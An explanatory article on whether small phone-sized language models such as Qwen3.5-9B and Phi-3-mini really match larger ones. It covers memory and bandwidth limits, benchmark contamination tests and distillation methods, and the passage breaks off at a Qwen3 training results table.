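# How small language models for phones are reported to match much larger ones

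## Model size, memory and speed on a phone

Developers of small language models now report that models with about 9 billion parameters match models several times their size on standard tests. The best-known example is Qwen3.5-9B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in March 2026. People soon compared it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about thirteen times as many parameters. Nine billion parameters is close to the most a high-end phone can hold, so if these models truly match larger ones, a phone could do what otherwise requires a much larger machine.

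### Parameters, tokens and two kinds of model

A language model is a very large calculation, and its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers in it that are set during training. "9B" in a model's name means 9 billion parameters. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. This loop limits how fast the model can answer.

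The context window is the most tokens a model can hold at once, counting the prompt, any reasoning and the answer. Qwen3.5-9B has a window of 262,000 tokens, according to *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. Qwen3.5-9B also has a reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps take up space in the window and take time to produce, even if the user never looks at them.

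Models also differ in how many of their parameters they use to produce each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model has parallel blocks called experts in many of its layers, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token. Developers often put both numbers in the name. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from the same family as the 9B model, has 35 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones. Qwen3.5-9B is dense, so its two numbers are the same. gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model, and the 120 in its name is roughly its total parameters in billions, so "9 against 120" compares how much the two models store, not how much work they do per token.

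### Memory

The memory that the weights take up follows from a short formula:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 9 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 18 gigabytes (GB). Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the model in proportion, so at 4 bits the same model needs 4.5 GB.

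In practice, the 4-bit figure is closer to 6 GB, Artificial Analysis's estimate for Qwen3.5-9B. Quantized files also contain scaling factors that turn the short codes back into usable numbers, and they often keep some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The program that runs the model needs memory too. Google adds 20 percent for such overhead in its memory table for Gemma 4 models, which would raise 4.5 GB to 5.4 GB. Apple measured the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B at 17.46 GB with 16-bit weights and 5.61 GB with 4-bit weights, where the formula gives 16 GB and 4 GB.

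Part of that gap is the stored context. Inside the model, attention layers relate each token to the ones before it. For every token, each of these layers computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and it needs them again for every later token. Recomputing them each time would be very slow, so the software keeps them in memory. This store is the KV cache, and it grows with every token of prompt, reasoning or answer:

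cache in bytes = tokens × layers × numbers per layer for each token × bytes per number

A dense model of about 8 billion parameters typically has 36 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes per number. Each token in the context therefore adds about 147 kilobytes of keys and values. A context of 8,000 tokens takes 1.2 GB, and one of 262,000 tokens would take almost 39 GB, several times as much as the 4-bit weights. Some newer designs need far less, because they share keys and values between layers or store them for fewer layers. Even so, the long contexts that developers advertise are mostly out of reach on a phone, where the usable context is often under 4,000 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology*.

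The same document uses a working rule that a model is phone-sized if its quantized weights and the cache for 8,000 tokens fit together in 8 GB. A 9B model at 4 bits needs roughly 7 GB on the figures above, so it barely fits. At 16 bits it far exceeds the limit. The 8 GB limit is reasonable for the phones now on sale. Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) gives 12 GB as the minimum for Google's most advanced phone AI features, and the operating system and open apps have to share that memory with the model.

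### Speed

A phone's chip can keep only a small amount of data on the chip itself, far less than several gigabytes of weights. For each new token it therefore has to read all the active weights from main memory again. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that memory can deliver, sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Apple's M5 laptop chip has 28 percent more memory bandwidth than the M4 and new circuits for the matrix multiplications that language models rely on. In Apple's tests of six models, the M5 produced the first token 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast as the M4, but later tokens only 19 to 27 percent faster. The speed of the first token depends on how fast the chip calculates, because it can process the whole prompt in parallel and use each weight many times after reading it once. For later tokens, the chip spends most of its time waiting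 for data from memory.

Apple (2026) says the A20 Pro chip in the current iPhone 18 Pro has 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the previous year's A19 Pro, but doesn't give a figure in gigabytes. MacRumors (2026) puts the A19 Pro at 76.8 GB per second, which implies about 115 GB per second for the A20 Pro. At that bandwidth, a 9B model at 4 bits has a ceiling of about 26 tokens per second if the chip reads 4.5 GB from memory for each token, and about 19 if it reads 6 GB. The true ceiling is somewhere between, because the chip doesn't have to read all 6 GB for each token. The same calculation for the iPhone 17 Pro, which has the A19 Pro, gives 17 and 13.

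The table below applies the plain formula, without overhead, to four sizes of model at 4 bits on the iPhone 18 Pro.

| Model | Memory for weights | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 3B | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 77 |
| Dense, 9B | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 26 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 26B total, 4B active | 13 GB | 2 GB | 58 |
| Dense, 27B | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 9 |

Memory use depends on a model's total parameters, while speed depends on how many are active for each token. The third row has the dimensions of Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, which is too large for this phone's memory but would otherwise run faster than the 9B model. Google explains that the software must load all 26 billion parameters to keep the model fast, because the router may select any expert for the next token.

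Real speeds are lower than these ceilings. The chip has to read the KV cache as well as the weights, so a context of 8,000 tokens, which takes up 1.2 GB, would cut the lower estimate for the 9B model from 19 to about 16 tokens per second. Phones also slow their chips when they get hot. Speculative decoding can raise the speed. A much smaller draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in a single pass over its weights, so one reading of memory can yield more than one token. Google supplies a draft model with every Gemma 4 model. The speedup depends on how often the guesses are right.

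The speed ceiling causes long waits in reasoning mode. At 19 tokens per second, a model that writes 5,000 tokens of intermediate steps takes more than four minutes to reach its answer.

### Keeping part of the model in storage

Phones have far more flash storage, which holds photos and apps, than working memory, but flash is much slower. Apple says an ordinary mixture-of-experts model cannot keep its experts in flash because the phone would have to fetch new ones from this slower storage for every token. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced model instead chooses experts much less often. Its full 20 billion parameters stay in flash. When a prompt arrives, a small dense block selects a set of experts, and the phone loads them into memory beside a large group of shared weights that are always in use. The selection changes only occasionally while the model writes its answer. The result behaves like a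 dense model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, depending on the task.

*Millie 2* (2026) describes a 177-billion-parameter model that runs on phones. Compressed to an average of 2.54 or 1.66 bits per weight, the model takes up about 56 GB or 37 GB, too much for any phone's working memory. Routed experts make up about 68 percent of the parameters and lookup tables another 29 percent. To process a long prompt, the phone sends a batch of tokens through one layer at a time. It loads that layer's experts once, and each token uses ten of the 512, so many tokens share one slow load. Tokens can't share loads this way when the model is writing, because each new token has to pass through every layer before the next one can begin. The 8 GB rule therefore applies to ordinary models run in the ordinary way, including the 9B models that their developers say match larger ones.

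### The models built into phones at the end of 2026

The models that phone makers install have fewer than 9 billion active parameters, which is the count that matters for speed. Apple has two: AFM 3 Core, a dense model with 3 billion parameters, and Core Advanced, which has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active. In iOS 27, the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max run the larger model, while the iPhone 15 Pro models and the rest of the iPhone 16 and 17 range run the smaller one, according to Apple staff in the developer forum thread *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*. A developer in that thread found context windows of about 8,000 tokens for the larger model and 4,000 for the smaller.

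Google's built-in model, Gemini Nano 4, is based on two open models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, according to Chou and Chang (2026) in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*. The "E" stands for effective parameters. E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters but 5.1 billion in all, according to AI Engineer (2026). The rest are in large tables from which the model looks up only a few entries for each token. In Google's special format for phones, E2B needs 1.1 GB and E4B needs 2.5 GB. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists Gemini Nano 4 on the four Pixel 11 phones and three Samsung folding phones.

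The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise puts the practical limit on flagship phones at about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Anyone who wants a 9B model on a phone has to install it separately, and it runs more slowly.

### Four meanings of "matches"

Most headlines about small models are based on a small model having the same average score as a large one over a chosen set of tests. For example, Artificial Analysis rates phone-sized models by a simple average over five tests, which cover the use of software tools, instruction following, factual knowledge, graduate-level science and competition mathematics. A model that scores 90 in mathematics and 10 in factual knowledge has the same average as one that scores 50 in both, though few people would call the two interchangeable. The average also depends on the choice of tests. Small models can store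 fewer facts, so leaving out a knowledge test makes them look better relative to large models.

The claim that the small model matches the large one on every test is much stronger, and a single clear shortfall refutes it. Artificial Analysis ranked Qwen3.5-9B first among models under 10 billion parameters on its overall index, but in the same report called the model's factual knowledge a relative weakness.

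"Matches" can also mean the same score at equal answer length. Models that write more intermediate steps often score better, and small models may write a great many. On that index, Qwen3.5-9B produced about 260 million tokens, against 98 million for the 27B model of the same family and 86 million for the largest, which has 397 billion parameters. A small model that equals a larger one by writing three times as much may fall behind when length is limited, as it is on a phone. In its phone tests, Artificial Analysis allows 16,000 tokens for prompt and answer together and marks an attempt wrong if the model reaches the limit before giving a final answer. It also reports results under a one-minute limit, which leaves room for about 1,100 tokens at 19 tokens per second.

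A phone's owner cares about the last meaning, that the compressed version the phone runs gets the same score. Developers normally report scores for the weights they release, and for Qwen3.5-9B those are 16-bit weights that take up 18 GB. Alibaba released no 4-bit version at launch, so people who wanted one had to rely on conversions made by others. Artificial Analysis tests the quantized versions for this reason and warns that their scores can differ from those of the same model elsewhere on its site. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models with most of their weights already in a 4-bit format, so the published scores for gpt-oss-120b are for the compressed model. Comparing published scores therefore means comparing a 9B model in a form too big for any phone with a larger model whose scores already reflect any loss from compression.

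## Phi-3-mini (2024) and the test for memorized benchmarks

Claims that a phone-sized model matches a much larger one predate Qwen3.5-9B. In April 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters. In its *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft reported that it performed on a par with GPT-3.5, which had powered the first version of ChatGPT, and with Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 45 billion total parameters. At 4 bits per weight, the model took up about 1.8 GB and generated more than 12 tokens per second on an iPhone 14.

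Microsoft compared the models on 20 standard benchmarks, using the same in-house software for each model. The table gives five of the results and the average, in percent.

| Benchmark | Content | Phi-3-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| GSM8k | School mathematics problems | 82.5 | 78.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 41.3 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 58.5 | 62.2 |
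| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 64.0 | 85.8 |
| Average of all 20 | | 69.7 | 72.8 |

Phi-3-mini beat GPT-3.5 on only five of the 20 benchmarks, so the claim that it matched GPT-3.5 rested on their averages being close. The gap was clearly widest on TriviaQA, and without that benchmark the difference in averages would shrink from 3.1 points to about 2.1. Microsoft acknowledged that a model of this size can't store much factual knowledge and suggested connecting it to a search engine.

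### Filtered and synthetic training data

Microsoft credited the training data for phi-3-mini's performance, since the model's design was much like that of Meta's Llama 2. The approach dates to *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) by Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, also at Microsoft. They trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 6 billion tokens of carefully selected web data and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. Researchers call model-written text synthetic data.

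For Phi-3-mini, the company scaled this up to 3.3 trillion tokens, in two phases. The first used mostly web pages filtered by "educational level" to teach general knowledge and language. The second combined an even more strictly filtered part of those pages with synthetic text meant to teach logical reasoning and particular skills.

Filtering the training data should help a small model because its parameters can store only a limited amount of information. Microsoft gave the example of a page with the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day. A very large model may benefit from training on such a page, but a small one would use capacity on it that it could use for reasoning.

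The case for synthetic text rests more on how models learn. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), by Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, on a 14-billion-parameter successor, points out that a person's solution to a mathematics problem may begin with the final answer, because people go back and edit. A model learning to predict the next token then has to produce the answer before the steps that lead to it. When a language model writes the solution, it predicts each token from the ones before it, which makes the reasoning easier for another model to learn. Synthetic text is also closer in form to the answers users will ask for.

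Microsoft tested the recipe on phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that a version trained only on filtered web text scored under 3 percent on GSM8k. With synthetic text added, it scored 44.6 percent, solving the problems by writing code, and a version trained without any web text scored 40.2 percent. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the synthetic text. This is consistent with the text having taught mathematics, but also with it having contained problems very like those in GSM8k.

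### Contamination and how to detect it

A benchmark measures ability only if its questions are new to the model. Contamination occurs when benchmark questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. This happens easily because developers collect text in bulk from the web, where the questions and their solutions are posted. Developers try to delete passages that share long strings of words with a benchmark, but this doesn't catch paraphrases. Synthetic data can also cause contamination, since a model that has read the benchmark may write exercises that resemble it.

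Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behavior. The most direct method is to write new questions like those in the benchmark and see whether the model's score drops, but this works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

An easier method is to reword the old questions. *MathConstruct* (2025), which introduces a benchmark built from olympiad problems, reports that rephrasing them with GPT-4o barely changed the scores of 12 models. OpenAI's o1-mini dropped by 4.0 ± 3.6 points, which is no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. But rewording doesn't change the mathematics, so a model that has memorized the solution may still get the answer right.

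Changing the numbers in a problem is a stricter test, because the memorized answer is then wrong. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a test on GSM8k that counted logical errors separately from arithmetic errors. From the original problems to the altered ones, the rate of logical errors rose by 6 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 2B and by 4 points for Mistral 7B. It fell by 2 points for Phi-3-mini, so this test gives no sign that Phi-3-mini had memorized GSM8k.

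Researchers can also give a model the opening words of a benchmark question and ask it to continue. If it reproduces the rest word for word, the question was probably in its training data.

### GSM1k: new school mathematics problems

The data company Scale AI applied the first method to GSM8k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), commissioning 1,205 new problems called GSM1k. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems that took a given number of steps and wrote a new one that took the same number, without help from any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. The team started with 2,108 problems, and after these checks it also removed some so that the answers would be about as large as those in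 GSM8k.

The team then checked whether the two sets were equally hard. People who looked for the one new problem among four old ones picked it 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models trained before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both sets.

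The table shows some of the scores, in percent, with the change rounded to whole points.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.8 | 74.8 | −4 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | −3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | 0 |
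| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2 |

The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems than on the old ones in almost every version and size, while the largest models of the time did about equally well on both. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers of large models may filter their data more carefully, or that large models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

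Phi-3-mini's score fell less between GSM8k and GSM1k than the family's reputation suggests. It was 2.8 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8k and practically level with it on GSM1k. The 4-point drop is not large, because a score near 75 percent on 1,205 questions has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The drop also depended on the prompt, which normally includes five solved examples from GSM8k itself. When the team used other examples and a different wording for the answer, Phi-3-mini scored 80.7 on the old problems and 80.0 on the new ones, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.9. On school mathematics, Microsoft's claim therefore held up on problems the model had never seen.

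*Excess Separability* (2026) objects that a drop on GSM1k is as consistent with imperfect matching as with memorization, because the new problems may be harder in some way that nobody measured. That is possible, but people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the originals, and Claude 3 Opus scored higher on them even though its score had plenty of room to fall.

Memorization doesn't explain all of the drops in score. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a model gives memorized text a high probability, so they measured how probable each model made the text of GSM8k. They found only a modest correlation with the size of the drop. One model with a 7-point drop gave GSM8k a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these scores passed on the correct reasoning but not the questions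 themselves. Developers may also collect training text that resembles a benchmark, or choose which version of a model to release by its benchmark score. Either practice would raise the GSM8k score without leaking any questions.

### Completing MATH-500 problems from partial text

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, could complete problems from MATH-500. This set of 500 competition problems was also used in an August 2026 test of models on an iPhone. They gave each model the first part of a problem as plain text, let it continue with the most probable token at each step, and counted how often the continuation exactly matched the rest of the problem.

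Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of a problem exactly in 54.6 percent of cases when given the first 60 percent, and in 39.2 percent when given the first 40 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, did so in 3.8 percent of cases when given the first 60 percent, which gives an idea of how many endings a model can simply guess. In one case Qwen2.5-7B, the general model of the same size as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which is about perfect powers, word for word and then solved it.

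A strong mathematics model might be better than Llama at guessing the rest of a problem, so the Fudan University group ran the same test on problems published after Qwen2.5. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none from LiveMathBench's May 2025 set or from the 2025 AIME, an American competition. It also completed almost none from MinervaMath, an older, less widely used set. Skill at guessing would have helped on all three sets, so memorization is the better explanation for the model's MATH-500 results.

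The group had started from an odd result in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and those that pass a check become more likely. Other researchers had rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its MATH-500 score still rose. The same procedure did little for Llama. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. They concluded that random rewards had mostly helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorized.

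### Contamination tests of 2026

The completion test can itself raise false alarms, according to *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026), an audit done at Meta on seven small models. Some researchers count a continuation as memorized if it overlaps strongly with the original, even if it isn't an exact match. By that standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appeared to have memorized 31.5 percent of the problems with eight words or fewer left to complete, but only 5.5 percent of those with at least 25 left. Short endings are often predictable. When models saw 80 percent of the text of recent AIME problems, 8.6 percent of their completions matched the original exactly, because many of these problems end in a stock request such as "Find m+n". When they saw 60 percent or less, none matched exactly, so the main finding of Wu and colleagues stands.

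To separate memory from guessing, Anand compared each model with models from other families on the same problem and counted only the completions that the others could not produce. These made up 11.4 percent of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 1.4 percent for the newer Qwen3-4B and 0.6 percent for Qwen3-1.7B.

This looks reassuring for Qwen3, but the test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on text from its much larger R1 model. The starting model had reproduced more than half of MATH-500, and the finished one reproduced 2.6 percent exactly. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B. The base model completed 32.0 percent of the problems, and the version trained further as a chat assistant completed 5.8 percent. Further training seems to suppress recitation. It is unclear whether it also removes the advantage that contamination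 gives on the benchmark, and Anand treats the R1-Distill result as consistent with hidden contamination but not proof of it. Nearly all the small models that people download have had such further training, so a clean completion test is weak evidence that they are uncontaminated.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a test for memorized benchmarks, called CoDeC, that does not depend on recitation. It compares the probability a model gives to a benchmark text on its own with the probability it gives to the same text after other examples from that benchmark. The examples normally make unfamiliar text easier to predict, but they often make memorized text harder to predict. On GSM8k, the share of texts that became harder to predict ranged from 21.2 percent for Gemma 2 2B to 78.1 percent for Falcon3-3B, with Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B in between. On two less common benchmarks, the share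 stayed below 10 percent for all four models.

As a control, the researchers gave the arithmetic operators in GSM8k new meanings and rewrote the solutions to match, and the share fell to zero for every model. This control is weaker than it looks, because an example that shows the invented rules would probably make the text after it easier to predict for any model, whether or not it had memorized the originals.

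### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that training a model on text resembling a benchmark is a legitimate way to teach it. People get better at word problems by working through thousands of them, and this isn't considered cheating. If the developers are right, a small model trained on such text really has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The best evidence for this reply comes from fresh tests. Abdin and colleagues tested Phi-4 on the AMC-10 and AMC-12 competitions of November 2024, which took place after they had collected all their training data, so the model cannot have memorized the questions. They looked at the scores only after fixing every setting of the final model. Phi-4 outscored both models of similar size and much larger ones. The GSM1k results also support the reply. Phi-2 had one of the larger drops but still solved half of the new problems,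 scoring only 4 points below Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

The model's abilities may still be narrower than its scores suggest. On MATH, Phi-4 scored 80.4 and GPT-4o, its larger teacher model, scored 74.6. But on an internal Microsoft benchmark made up mostly of questions the team wrote itself, Phi-4 scored 56.2 and GPT-4o scored 72.4. This is only weak evidence, because the internal questions may test other skills.

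Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested the reply in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They first searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for look-alikes, texts that pose the same task as a benchmark question in different words. Every question in MBPP, a set of small programming tasks, had at least one look-alike, as did 76 percent of the questions in a set of competition programming problems. The best single standard filter removed only 6.5 percent of the look-alikes.

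They then trained Olmo 3 on look-alikes of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark that asks for deductions from stories such as murder mysteries, and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose equally on both, from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent. This supports the developers, because memory of particular questions can't explain the gain on the half without look-alikes. But on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, accuracy stayed at about 28 percent. The model had apparently improved at MuSR without getting better at solving mysteries, though TrueDetective is a poor control because Olmo 3 scores little better than chance on it.

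Other benchmarks gave different results. Training on look-alikes of MBPP tasks raised accuracy on unseen MBPP tasks by about 7 points and on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. This result supports the reply most clearly, since the model had learned something about programming in general. Look-alikes of logic-grid puzzles barely helped, and one variant made the model worse.

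A small share of look-alike questions in the training data can raise a benchmark score. When 500 of 10,000 training examples were look-alikes of MuSR questions, four for each of 125 questions, the base version of Qwen3.5-9B scored 11.4 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than a copy trained without them. Qwen3-8B gained 9.9 points. A set like GSM1k, which has new questions in the style of an old benchmark, can therefore expose a model that has memorized the old questions, but a model that has learned the style will do well on both. Testing whether the model has learned the underlying skill requires a different benchmark for the same skill, on which the model does clearly better than chance.

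## Qwen3-8B (2025) and distillation from a larger model

The Phi models learned partly from text that a larger model had written. Distillation extends this idea by training a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another model, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, an earlier relative of Qwen3.5-9B, this way in 2025. In a comparison Alibaba published, distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time.

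### What the teacher's probabilities add

The term "knowledge distillation" comes from Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, whose paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) described a method for transferring what a large, unwieldy model had learned to a small one.

In ordinary training, a language model learns only which token came next. If a text reads "The doctor prescribed a course of antibiotics", the model learns at the last position that "antibiotics" was right and every other token was wrong. In distillation, a trained teacher model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has 151,669 entries in the Qwen3 models. It might give "steroids" and "treatment" fairly high probabilities and "gravel" almost none, and the student can learn from all of these probabilities at that one position.

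According to the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), Hinton's main observation was that the relative sizes of even very small probabilities carry a lot of knowledge. But very small numbers hardly affect training, so Hinton and his co-authors flattened the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A temperature of 2 turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20).

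They also kept a small part of the training aimed at the true answer. A small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, and they found that it helps if its errors lean towards the right answer.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Training needs a single number for how far the student is from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two versions. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, and the sums run over all tokens, then:

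forward KL = sum of p × ln(p ÷ q)

reverse KL = sum of q × ln(q ÷ p)

Both are zero when the two models agree completely and positive otherwise. The unit is the nat, because the formulas use natural logarithms. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the teacher gives them (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student gives them (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Then:

forward KL = 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.25) = 0.236 − 0.045 − 0.092 ≈ 0.099

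reverse KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.7) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.2) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.1) = −0.168 + 0.056 + 0.229 ≈ 0.117

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalizes a student for rarely producing tokens the teacher often would. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight, so it mainly penalizes frequent use of tokens the teacher would rarely produce. In the example, the third token adds the most to the reverse KL because the student gives it 2.5 times the teacher's probability.

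The choice matters most when the student can't match the teacher, which is normal for a small model. The table adds two poor students to the first one and keeps the teacher the same.

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.099 | 0.117 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (spread evenly) | 0.297 | 0.324 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 (nearly always the same token) | 0.594 | 0.277 |

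The forward KL favors the poor student that spreads its probability evenly, and the reverse KL favors the one that nearly always picks the teacher's first choice. Researchers call these tendencies mode-covering and mode-seeking. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* that the forward KL pushes a small student to cover everything the teacher might write, and that when the student lacks the capacity for this, its probabilities become too broad and it makes things up. For a mathematics problem, learning one method reliably is usually better than learning five partially.

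The only part of the forward KL that depends on the student is the average of −ln q over the tokens the teacher would pick. A developer can therefore minimize the forward KL, on average, by having the teacher write many answers and training the student to predict them token by token. This requires only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. The reverse KL is an average over the tokens the student would pick, so it calls for text written by the student.

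### Text from the teacher or from the student

Training on the teacher's text is called off-policy distillation, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for how a model chooses its next step. The teacher answers a large set of prompts once, the developer throws out bad answers, and the student learns to predict the remaining answers.

The weakness of this method is that the student only practises continuing text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. Once it makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, its training no longer covers the situation, and another mistake is more likely. The risk grows with the length of the text. A student with a one in a thousand chance of such a mistake at each token would have less than a 1 percent chance of writing 5,000 tokens without one.

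On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text instead:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher processes the finished answer and computes the probability it would have given each token. This takes one pass, because the teacher doesn't have to write anything.
3. For each token, the software subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's. Averaged over the student's choices, this difference is the reverse KL.
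4. An update to the student makes tokens with a large positive difference less likely, and tokens the teacher rated more highly than the student did more likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

In the three-token example, a student that wrote the third token would get a penalty of ln(0.25 ÷ 0.1), or 0.92. If it wrote the first, it would get a reward of 0.34.

*On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a real example. A 4B student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The 235B teacher, which solved the question correctly, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began each mistake in the student's reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

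Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own text, but the model gets only one score for each attempt, however long the attempt was. If the answer is wrong, the score doesn't show whether the model set up the problem badly or made a mistake in the last addition. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token.

However, the reverse KL only scores tokens the student writes, so the student can't learn a token it never writes. Developers therefore usually train the student on the teacher's text first, to introduce new ways of reasoning, and then on its own. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) gives a typical recipe for a 4B student and a teacher with 30 billion total parameters. The student first learns from 20,000 of the teacher's solutions, with a mixture of the forward KL and ordinary next-token training. It then writes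 four answers to each of 50,000 other prompts and learns from them with the reverse KL alone.

How much on-policy training improves on off-policy training depends on the case. Ye and colleagues at Microsoft compared the two on Qwen3-8B. The teacher was the same model with helpful notes in its prompt, and the student had to do as well without them. On 1,000 mathematics problems, the student's score rose from 75.0 percent to 78.5 with off-policy training and 79.7 with on-policy training. The gap was wider for a 3B Llama model answering medical questions, which scored 71.0 with off-policy training and 76.3 with on-policy training, but the same model did slightly better on a safety task with off-policy training. The gains in mathematics may be modest because the teacher and student differed only in the notes, so the student's text was always close to the teacher's.

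### How Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B

The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, published by Alibaba's Qwen team in May 2025, describes models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. After basic training on text, the largest ones went through four more stages. The first taught them long reasoning from example solutions, and the second used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third taught them to work with reasoning mode on or off, and the fourth used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task.

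For six smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, Alibaba replaced these stages with two phases of distillation. In the first, each model learned from text that teacher models had written with and without reasoning. In the second, each model wrote its own answers, and Alibaba trained it to match the probabilities that Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B gave each token.

Alibaba tested whether distillation was better than reinforcement learning by taking the 8B model after the first phase and training it further with each method, using only mathematics and programming prompts. The scores are in percent. AIME is an American mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

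| Training of the 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

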